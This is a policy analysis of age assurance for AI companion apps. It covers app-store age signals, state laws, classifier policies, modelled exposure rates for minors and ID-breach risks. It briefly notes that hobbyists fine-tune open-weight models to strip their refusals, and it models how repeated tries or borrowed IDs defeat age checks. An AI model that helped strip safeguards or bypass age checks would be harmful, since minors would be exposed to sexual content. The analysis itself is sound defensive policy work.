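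In March 2026, OpenAI published written policies for teenage users, described in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). An operator gives a language model one of these policies and a message, and the model classifies whether the message breaks the policy. Separate policies cover graphic sexual content and romantic or violent role play. The policies work with OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a free model that operators can run on their own computers, and with other reasoning models.

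The role-play policy is particularly useful for companion apps because it can detect romantic role-play before it becomes explicit. OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and gives no error rates in the announcement. An operator would need to test them on its own conversations, including long ones, where filters tend to fail.

Anthropic says it may provide a child-safety system prompt, but warns that such measures are "not infallible". Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* argues that operators are best placed to deal with the risks of their own products because they control the design and the user base.

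None of these tools determines the user's age. The operator has to do that first, then choose the right filter or put the age in the system prompt. Providers already accept a safety identifier with each request, so they could also accept an age band and apply stricter refusals automatically. But an operator that had mistaken a 15-year-old for an adult would still send the wrong band.

### How an age signal reaches an app

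App stores and device makers have the opposite problem to model providers. They may know the user's age but don't see the conversation. Apple's system for new accounts in Texas, which it introduced on 4 June 2026, works roughly as follows:

1. Someone creates an Apple account. An adult has to confirm that they are 18 or older to use certain features.
2. A user under 18 has to join a Family Sharing group, which links the account to a parent or guardian.
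3. When the minor tries to download an app, a parent has to approve it, whatever the app's age rating. Apple doesn't let parents turn this requirement off.
4. The app asks for the user's age through the Declared Age Range interface. It receives one of four bands (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over) but no birth date.
5. The app also learns how the age was established. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Apple prepares developers for Texas parental consent law*, this could be a credit card or government ID check.
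6. The operator has to act on the band. An adults-only companion should refuse a user in the 16 to 17 band, and one with a teen mode should turn it on.
7. If the operator later makes a significant change to the app, it has to ask for the parent's consent again. The parent can also withdraw consent.

Step 7 could matter a great deal for companion apps. If an operator added erotic role play to an app that a parent had approved for homework help, the parent should get a new approval request. But the operator decides whether to report the change, and an update to the underlying model might make replies more sexual without anyone planning it.

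Google's equivalent is the Play Age Signals interface. As introduced in late 2025, it gives the app an age range and a status, which can show that Google has verified the user as an adult or that a parent supervises the account. The status can also be "unknown". An operator that treats users with unknown status as adults loses most of the benefit, while one that treats them as minors has to offer adults another way to prove their age.

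Apple also now stops people in some countries from downloading apps rated 18+ until it has confirmed that they are adults, according to Help Net Security's *Apple blocks 18+ app downloads in select markets*. This spares users a separate age check in the app, though local law may still require the operator to run one.

### State laws and the Texas injunction

Texas, Utah and Louisiana require app stores to verify users' ages and obtain parental consent for minors. California's AB 1043, signed in October 2025, requires operating systems only to ask for an age or birth date when someone sets up an account and to pass the resulting age band to apps.

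| Law | How the age is established | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 2420 | The app store verifies it | Due on 1 January 2026; blocked in December 2025; Apple applied it to new accounts from 4 June 2026 |
| Utah's app-store law | The app store verifies it | Apple scheduled age signals for new accounts from 6 May 2026 |
| Louisiana's app-store law | The app store verifies it | Apple scheduled age signals for new accounts from 1 July 2026 |
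| California AB 1043 | The person setting up the account states it | From 1 January 2027; devices already set up by 1 July 2027 |

On 23 December 2025, a federal judge, Robert Pitman, suspended the Texas law because it probably violated the First Amendment. He compared it to making every bookshop check customers' ages at the door and get a parent's permission before selling a child any book. Apple announced in *Update on age requirements for apps distributed in Texas* that it was pausing its plans to comply. A later ruling lifted the injunction, and Apple then put those plans into effect, according to PPC Land's *Apple activates Texas SB 2420 age rules for App Store*.

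Pitman's comparison is more about the law's breadth than about age checks themselves. The Texas pornography law that the Supreme Court upheld in *Paxton* applied only to sites with a large share of sexual material, while SB 2420 also covers weather and Bible apps. A law that required app stores to check ages only for apps offering sexual content would be closer to the one the Court upheld.

California's AB 1043 avoids much of this dispute by demanding less proof of age, but it is strict about what operators must do with the age signal. An app must request the signal when a user downloads and opens it. From then on, the law treats the operator as knowing the user's age band, even if the operator ignores the signal. This removes the advantage that operators gain from not asking under the actual-knowledge standard.

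AB 1043 also requires an operator to rely on clear and convincing information that a user's age differs from the signal. If a user with an adult signal mentions school once, that probably wouldn't meet the test, but repeatedly giving an age of 13 and discussing eighth-grade homework might. An operator that already analyses conversations for age would therefore find it hard to defend ignoring the result. As signed, the law sets penalties of up to $2,500 per affected child for negligent violations and up to $7,500 for intentional ones.

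Germany has recently required operating systems and app markets to include parental controls, according to *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*. In the UK, Ofcom favours a "whole-of-system" approach that includes app stores and device makers, and has promised a report on app-store protections by January 2027, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin.

### Where the signal is missing or wrong

An age signal describes the owner of an account, who may not be the person using the device. If a family tablet uses the mother's account, every app on it receives an adult age signal even when her 12-year-old is using it. California's law expressly protects the device maker, the store and the app developer from liability when someone other than the registered user is using the device. That is fair to a company that couldn't have known, but households commonly share devices this way, and the law leaves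 their children unprotected.

Websites are a larger gap because a teenager can open one without downloading anything from an app store. Character.AI and Grok both run in a browser, and the app-store laws don't require browsers to pass on an age band. An operator that Apple rejected, or that never wanted to deal with Apple's rules, can reach the same users through a website. A store check would have had little effect on the pornography market, which consists mostly of websites.

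Some of the age signals that apps receive from app stores and devices are only self-declared ages passed along. On the Apple Developer Forums' *Declared Age Range* page, a developer asked whether apps in Brazil should accept the category "selfDeclared" when complying with the law there. California's system relies on stated ages by design. A parent setting up a 10-year-old's phone will usually give the right birth date, having little reason not to, but a 16-year-old setting up their own phone has a reason to lie about their age.

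Apple's Texas rules apply only to accounts created from 4 June 2026, so they don't cover a 15-year-old who has had an account since the age of 11. For several years, the rules will most affect teenagers who get their first phone or open a second account.

The 18+ download block depends on the app's rating, which Apple bases on the developer's answers to a questionnaire. An operator that describes its companion as a storytelling app with mild romance might get a lower rating. User-made characters make the answers harder to check, because the app may contain thousands of scenes that no reviewer has opened.

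The interface also has to work. In July 2026, a developer wrote on the Apple Developer Forums that the Texas signal stayed off in the company's tests, even for a person in Texas with a Texas account. This is only one unconfirmed report, but it suggests that operators should log how often they receive an age band, since a missing signal could otherwise go unnoticed for months.

### Models that run without a provider

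None of a model provider's controls apply when an operator runs an open-weight model. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own or rented computers. The developer doesn't receive users' requests, so it can't monitor them. Its licence may forbid certain uses, but the developer can't switch off a copy somebody already has.

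Hobbyists can also remove an open-weight model's default refusals by fine-tuning it on sexual stories, then share the altered version. An operator like Chub AI, which got all its models from hobbyists, would lose none of its models if every commercial provider banned erotic chat.

A teenager can also run a model at home, where there is no operator to regulate and the only remaining controls are those on the device and in the household. This takes a fairly powerful computer and some technical skill, so teenagers are far more likely to use a website. The more serious problem is that one skilled adult can offer such a model to thousands of people through a website.

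A public service of that kind still depends on other companies. It has to rent computers, because running a model for thousands of users is expensive. It usually needs a way to take payments, and users have to find it through search engines, advertising or an app store. Each of these companies can refuse to deal with it. Ofcom is already working with the major search engines to make pornography sites without age checks less visible.

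Similar pressure from payment companies has led sites to remove large amounts of content. In December 2020, Visa and Mastercard stopped handling payments on Pornhub after reports of unlawful videos, and within days the site removed millions of uploads from unverified users. Such pressure can also lead sites to remove lawful material. In July 2025, the game stores Steam and Itch.io took down or hid many adult games after pressure from payment companies, and the developers had little chance to object.

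British courts can order payment, advertising and internet companies to withdraw from a service that breaks the Online Safety Act. But a text-only companion may fall outside the Act's pornography duties, so Ofcom might have no breach to take to court. A free service run by a volunteer on donated computers would be even harder to reach, though it would also struggle to grow.

### Who should carry the duty

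The best argument for having Apple and Google check users' ages is that they control most app downloads, while the number of companion operators is large and changing. Some operators are also small; Nomi, for example, had seven staff. A check by Apple or Google would cover Nomi's app as well as new apps that regulators don't yet know about. It would also spare adults from showing a passport to each app.

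Small operators may also handle age-check data poorly. In *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025), the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights warns that age checks could give smaller AI firms a valuable new store of personal information, which they might be tempted to use for advertising. An age band from the phone would give the operator much less personal information than a driving licence would.

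App makers also have a commercial interest in this argument. Meta has publicly supported app-store laws, which make Apple and Google responsible for the first age check. Apple has objected that the Texas law makes people hand over sensitive information even to check the weather or sports scores, as Storyboard18's *Apple to require parental approval for Texas teens' app downloads from 2026* reports. The objection is sound, although Apple also has an interest in avoiding the law's costs and possible liability. Most people who download apps never use a companion app, but a general store check would require them all to prove their age.

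The amount of data collected therefore depends on how legislators write the law. California's system collects only a stated age, which reveals little about the user but is weak evidence of their age. The Texas system gets better evidence by requiring more information from every user. A third design would require proof of age only when someone first tries to download an app with sexual content, and would let the store reuse the result. It would collect less data than the Texas system and be harder to deceive than California's, although a record that someone had tried to download such an app would itself be sensitive.

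The other objection is that dividing the work lets each company blame the next. *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem* (Ma, Dumaru et al., 2026) reviewed 85 publications on age checks for children. It describes how a user can supply evidence, a company check it and a service act on the result, with nobody in charge of the whole process. The publications rarely identified who was responsible when a check wrongly excluded a child, or how the child could appeal. Only 25 of the 85 discussed accuracy, error or fairness as a challenge, while 52 discussed rights and access.

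The same gap could appear when a companion app wrongly admits a child. Suppose a 14-year-old uses a phone that is still signed in to an older brother's account. The app store reports that the account belongs to an adult, the operator unlocks sexual role play, and a model rented from a provider writes it. The store can say that it described the account correctly, the operator can say that it relied on the store, and the provider can say that its contract made the operator responsible for minors.

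An app store's age signal should not replace the operator's duty, because only the operator can compare the age band with what the user writes and change the replies accordingly. The store should be responsible for how carefully it established the age, and the model provider for any warnings it ignored about an operator's traffic. California's rule on contradictory evidence divides responsibility similarly for apps, but it doesn't assign any to the model provider.

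## How much exposure remains when controls are combined

An operator, a model provider and an app store may all run controls, and each control misses some minors. The residual exposure depends on how those failures combine:

exposed minors = minors who try × chance of passing the age check × chance of escaping later detection × chance that the content controls fail

The probability at each step applies only to the minors who remain after the previous step. For later detection, the relevant figure is the miss rate among minors who passed the age check, which can be much higher than the rate among minors in general.

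### A worked example

Suppose 100,000 minors try to use a companion service in one month, and the service offers sexual chat to anyone it treats as an adult. If its age check wrongly accepts 12% of them, which is the rate reported for OpenAI's software, 12,000 minors get adult accounts. Suppose the operator also uses software that infers age from conversations, and it misses 10% of minors. If the two controls fail independently, 1,200 minors keep their adult accounts. These accounts have no sexual content filter, so all 1,200 minors can have sexual conversations. If the service instead filtered sexual content for everyone, and the filter failed for a quarter of these minors, 300 could have sexual conversations.

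The figure of 1,200 is probably too low, because minors who defeat one control may be more likely to defeat the other. A 17-year-old with a mature face may also write like an adult, and a teenager who has borrowed a licence has a reason not to mention school. If the 10% miss rate held for these 100,000 minors, the second control would miss 10,000 of them, so at most 10,000 could defeat both. But if the operator measured that rate on other people, such as volunteers in a test, all 12,000 could escape the second control in the worst case.

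The next table shows a case between these extremes, in which 10,000 of the minors are determined to get in and the two controls fail independently within each group.

| | 90,000 casual users | 10,000 determined users | All 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing the age check | 5% | 75% | 12% |
| Chance of escaping later detection | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| Minors who defeat both | 225 | 4,125 | 4,350 |

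More than three times as many minors get through as before, even though each control's overall error rate is unchanged. This is because later detection misses 36% of the minors who passed the age check, compared with 10% of minors overall. An operator that tested the controls separately would not discover this higher miss rate.

Controls work better together when they fail for different reasons. A teenager who passes a document check with an older brother's licence may still be identified by what they write afterwards. Combining a face scan with an analysis of writing style is less effective, because both tend to miss older teenagers.

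An estimate of how many minors get past an age check also has to count those who never face one. eSafety (2026) reviewed the first three months of Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media. Among parents whose child already had an account, about seven in ten said the child still had one on Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok. Of the parents whose child had kept an account, two thirds said this was partly because the child hadn't yet faced an age check, so a more accurate face scan would have made no difference to those children.

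Later detection helps only if it comes before a minor's first sexual conversation. Suppose a quarter of the 12,000 minors have such a conversation in their first week, and the software takes more than a week to identify them. Those 3,000 are exposed no matter how accurate the software eventually becomes. If it then misses 10% of the other 9,000, 3,900 are exposed in total. According to eSafety, age inference on some Australian platforms appeared to take months to produce a confident result.

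The formula also leaves out the 88,000 minors whom the age check correctly identified. If the operator gives them a teen mode whose filters fail for 2% of them, another 1,760 are exposed, which is more than the 1,200 who defeated both age controls in the first calculation. If the operator turns them away and a quarter move to services with no age check, 22,000 may be exposed elsewhere, and the operator's figures would not include them.

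### Repeated attempts

A minor with a 2% chance of passing on each try has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of passing at least once in ten independent tries. The 2% is close to the best result for 17-year-olds in NIST's face tests, according to Biometric Update.

Repeated attempts to pass a facial age check with the same face are not independent, because part of the error comes from the face. When NIST ran age-estimation algorithms on a phone video of one of its researchers, each algorithm's estimates varied between frames but stayed either above or below his true age.

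The table shows how much this matters. The middle column assumes that half of the variance in the error comes from the person and half from the individual picture, and that both parts are normally distributed.

| Tries allowed | Independent tries | Half of the variance stays the same | Same result every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 6% | 5% | 2% |
| 5 | 10% | 7% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 12% | 2% |

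If a minor changes the lighting or their appearance between tries, the results become less correlated, and the true figure moves closer to the one in the independent column.

Some Australian platforms allowed ten or more tries, although eSafety recommends no more than five. In the middle column, a limit of five reduces the share who pass from 12% to 7%. But a limit on each account does little if a teenager can open another account. eSafety also criticised platforms that let users repeat the same method every time someone flagged them as too young. It wants a second, stronger method at that point, such as a bank or document check.

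The operator can also keep failed results and average them with later ones. If a user gets three estimates of 19 and then one of 26, the average is below 21, and an app with a threshold of 25 should still ask for a document. *A-GE* (2026) tests a similar approach in its system, which judges age from a few seconds of a user's fine movements. The system averages results from two separate observations before it applies the age limit, so a second observation adds evidence without giving the user another chance to pass.

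Content filters also need a limit on repeated attempts. If a filter misses 1% of sexual replies, a user who prompts 50 of them has about a 39% chance of receiving at least one. If the service ends the scene after three blocked replies, the chance falls to about 3%, assuming the user can't restart it.

### Four designs compared

The comparison below uses one imaginary service with 100,000 minors and 900,000 adults, of whom 300,000 want sexual content. All the rates are assumptions for one month:

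- Half of the minors state an adult age.
- Filters fail at least once for 5% of the minors on restricted accounts.
- Age inference misses 12% of the minors who state an adult age, and another 10% of them have a sexual conversation before it flags them. It also flags 6% of adults, and a quarter of those never regain full access.
- A strong check, such as a document matched to a live face, wrongly accepts 5% of minors, mostly with borrowed identification. Monitoring stops half of them before a sexual conversation.
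- Of the adults who want sexual content, 15% can't or won't complete the strong check.

| Design | Minors exposed | Adults who want sexual content but can't get it | Data collected | Main costs to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration with a filter for stated minors | 52,500 | None | Stated age | Filters, legal risk |
| Age inference with appeal | 15,450 | 4,500 | Age profiles of all stated adults; selfies or documents from those who appeal | Inference software, appeals |
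| Sexual content off by default, strong check to unlock it, monitoring afterwards | 7,375 | 45,000 | Proof of age from those who unlock it; monitoring of their accounts | Checks, lost subscribers, filters |
| No sexual content for anyone | 5,000 | 300,000 | None for age | Filters on every model, loss of erotic business |

Self-declaration performs worst because half of the minors never reach the filter. Cutting the filter's failure rate from 5% to 1% would reduce exposure only from 52,500 to 50,500.

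Under the third design, filter failures expose more minors than age-check failures do. Of the 7,375 exposed minors, 4,875 are on restricted accounts where the filter failed, and 2,500 unlocked the adult service. The same improvement to the filter would cut the total to 3,475. An operator that already has a strong age check should therefore probably spend any additional money on filters.

A ban on sexual content for everyone exposes the fewest minors in this example. The gap may be larger in practice because the operator can use a model trained to refuse all erotica, whereas the other three designs need a model that can write it for adults. But 300,000 adults lose content they want, and some will move to services with weaker controls, where minors may follow them.

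Monitoring after a strong age check would mostly flag adults. If 255,000 adults and 5,000 minors unlock the content, a system that flags 6% of the adults and half of the minors would flag about six adults for every minor. It would be reasonable to ask flagged users to repeat the check, but not to close their accounts.

The checks themselves cost little. At 6p each, the median price British services paid, checking 300,000 adults would cost £18,000. If a tenth of the 45,000 adults who don't get through had been paying £10 a month, the operator would lose £45,000 in revenue every month.

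### Leaked documents

Every strong check that collects documents creates records that hackers could steal. In September 2026, an online marketplace offered scans of about 153 million driving licences from Canada and the United States. Smalley (2026), in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans*, reported that a journalist had traced the scans to IDScan, an American company that checks identity documents for other businesses. Whittaker (2026), in *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*, reported that IDScan told state authorities hackers had stolen at least 13 to 15 million licences. That was an early minimum, so it doesn't rule out the figure of 153 million.

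IDScan's customers include car rental firms, entertainment venues and cannabis shops, so the breach isn't evidence about any companion app. But companion operators rely on the same kind of supplier. Krebs (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms* that six members of Congress asked five identity companies in November how they store and share data. One was Persona, which checks ages for OpenAI and Character.AI. In their letter, the members did not accuse Persona of a breach.

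Deleting documents quickly limits how many a breach can expose. If 300,000 adults verify their age over a year and the supplier deletes each document after seven days, it holds about 5,800 at any moment. An intruder who keeps access can copy new documents as they arrive, and would collect about 75,000 in three months. Whittaker reports that the IDScan breach lasted at least several months.

Inferring users' ages and requesting documents only on appeal means collecting fewer documents, but those can still leak. The identity photos exposed in the Discord breach came from such appeals, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. A breach like this can expose adults whom an age check mistook for minors. On a companion service, it could also link their names to an interest in sexual chat.

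### Adults without documents

Document checks also exclude adults who have a legal right to the content. Besides the 2.6 million Americans with no government ID, 34.5 million lack an up-to-date one, according to an estimate cited by Transformer. They are disproportionately young or people of colour. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* reports that 11% of American adults and 60% of 15- to 19-year-olds have no driving licence or similar photo ID.

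The 60% includes 15-year-olds, so the share must be lower among those aged 18 and 19. Young adults are still the most likely to need a document, because a face scan with an age threshold of 25 sends almost every 18-year-old to a second check, and many of them may not have one. The operator can add bank, mobile network or credit card checks, but these also require the user to have the right account.

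Other adults lack a suitable phone or camera, or find the process too difficult. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* warns that offering them alternatives can create a tiered system, in which some people prove their age privately while others have to hand over far more information.

### Proving age without giving a name

A privacy-preserving credential separates proof of age from identity. It works roughly as follows:

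1. A bank, a government office or an age-check company establishes the user's age once.
2. It issues a digitally signed credential, which the user's phone stores in a wallet app.
3. When a companion service asks for proof, the phone produces a cryptographic proof that the holder is at least 18.
4. The service checks the proof without receiving a name or birth date.

*Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* lists three properties such a credential needs. Selective disclosure means it reveals only the necessary fact. Issuer unlinkability means the bank can't learn where the customer uses the credential. Verifier unlinkability means the companion service can't use the proofs to recognise or track the person.

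The strongest versions of privacy-preserving age checks use zero-knowledge proofs, which show a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A simpler version, batch issuance, gives the phone single-use vouchers with serial numbers. Two services can't link a person's vouchers if the phone uses each one only once, but the issuer could still recognise the vouchers and see where they were used. A user who sees "privacy-preserving" on an app's sign-up page can't tell which version the app uses.

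None of this stops an adult from lending a child a phone or setting it up for them. A stored credential makes such help last longer, because one successful check may open the service for months. A live check at every visit would require the adult to be there each time, but the company running the check would usually learn when and where the person used the service. Strong privacy also makes sharing harder to detect. Unless the system limits how often someone can use a credential, the operator can't tell whether one adult has unlocked 20 accounts.

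Alexis Hancock of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Transformer that she would prefer zero-knowledge proofs to other checks, but that no rules govern what companies do with the answers. If a user fails to prove they are 18 one week and succeeds the next, the company learns roughly when their birthday is and could add that to a profile built from other data.

*Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* concludes that no current method can maximise effectiveness, privacy and public acceptance at the same time. It generally prefers parental controls and checks on the user's own device. Where criminal law forbids giving material to minors, as with online pornography, it considers credentials the least intrusive acceptable option, because parental controls don't prove to the service that anyone checked the user's age. The case for credentials on a companion app with explicit role play is similar,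 even where the law doesn't yet treat text as pornography.

### Supportive uses for teenagers

Some teenagers use companions for reasons unrelated to sex. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Reddit users described using them for comfort at difficult moments, to explore their identity, and to practice conversations they found hard. Some also felt grief or distress when a service changed or disappeared, although they knew the character was artificial.

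These posts can't show how many teenagers benefit, and many also describe dependence, lost sleep or trouble with schoolwork. Losing access may help some users and harm others. But an operator that only wants to prevent sexual interactions doesn't have to ban teenagers outright. The third and fourth designs can let them keep using a companion for stories, homework or support on a bad day, which a ban would also remove.

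Crude filters can accidentally block harmless conversations, so an operator should count these alongside the sexual ones its filters miss. If it has to close chat to minors, giving them advance notice and a copy of their conversations would make the change less abrupt.

### Why accuracy alone can't settle the decision

If a supplier reports that its age check is 98% accurate, an operator can't tell from that figure alone whether to use it. The figure may combine results for 40-year-olds, who are easy to classify, with the harder cases of 17-year-olds. It also doesn't cover what happens after an error.

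Ma and colleagues argue that an age check should be judged as a whole process, from the evidence a user provides to the decision a service makes. They want studies to report the errors a check makes near the age limit, the consequences of wrongly admitting or refusing someone, what happens to the evidence, and how users can appeal. None of the 85 publications they reviewed evaluated the whole process, and none established how often a system is wrong about a 15-year-old.

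They suggest that the operator should first decide what the check will control, then what it needs to know about age, then what evidence is good enough, and only then which technology to buy. *A-GE*'s system was right 83.6% of the time with three seconds of movement data and 87.7% with six. Because it can run on the user's own device, it might be a reasonable way to choose a cautious default setting, where a mistake is easy to correct. But even with six seconds of data it is wrong about one time in eight, which is far too often for unlocking sexual role play.

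The principle behind this is proportionality, which means the required certainty should rise with the harm an error would cause. It doesn't specify how much certainty is enough, because somebody still has to compare the harm to an exposed 14-year-old with the harm to an adult who is locked out or whose licence leaks. But under this principle, an operator can't treat a good test score as a substitute for that comparison.

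Appeals need some record of the original age check, which seems to conflict with deleting the evidence promptly. Ma and colleagues propose deleting the evidence but keeping a record of how the service reached its conclusion. For example, the operator could store the date, method, supplier and result, but not the selfie. A rejected adult could then challenge the decision, and an auditor could find every account that was checked by a faulty version of the software.

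### Who should run each control and what to record

The table assigns each control to the company best placed to run it and lists the evidence that would show whether it works.

| Control | Responsible company | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Age signal | Distribution platform | How it established each age band; how often signals are missing or wrong |
| Strong age check | Operator, usually through a supplier | False acceptances and rejections by year of age and group; number of tries; outside attempts to defeat it |
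| Later age detection | Operator | Share of known minors found; days until detection; adults flagged; results of appeals |
| Refusals built into the model | Model provider | Outside tests of each model version, including long role play |
| Filters and teen mode | Operator | Sexual replies in sampled conversations with known minors; harmless messages blocked |
| Reports and incidents | Operator, with warnings from the provider and platform | Time from report to action; which control failed; what the company changed |

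Error rates should describe the decision the app makes. In *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026), a face estimator had an average error of only 2.94 years but a false rejection rate of 21.4% at an age limit of 60. Adding a margin around the limit reduced that rate to 11.0%. The study advises developers to state whether they fixed the margin before seeing the test results, because a margin chosen afterwards overstates how well the system will perform in use.

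The same study warns that software trained on declared birth dates learns to reproduce those dates, which may be false. A companion operator has the same problem whenever it tests age inference against the ages in its account records. A 15-year-old registered as 19 whom the software classed as an adult would count as a correct result. The operator needs a separate test group whose ages it has reliably established.

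The DRCF, a forum of British regulators, has proposed publishing simple accuracy ranges for age checks while keeping detailed statistics available. The detailed statistics include false positive rates and a comparison of errors between groups, all at a stated age limit. A companion operator would need results for an age limit of 18, because a check that works well at 13 may work badly at 18.

Tests need large samples to measure low failure rates. To measure a false acceptance rate of about 2% to within one percentage point, a tester needs roughly 750 participants aged 17, and another 750 for each group it reports separately. To be 95% confident that a filter misses sexual content in fewer than 0.1% of conversations, an auditor would have to check about 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and find it in none of them.

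Parents can also reveal failures if operators act on their reports. eSafety found that some social media platforms demanded proof, such as a lawyer's letter, that the person reporting a child was the parent. Others had moderators look for signs that the user was a child and left the account open if they found none. Better services responded to a report by checking the user's age again. A companion operator could do the same and suspend sexual content until the user passed. This would limit the harm from malicious reports, because an adult could restore access by passing the check.
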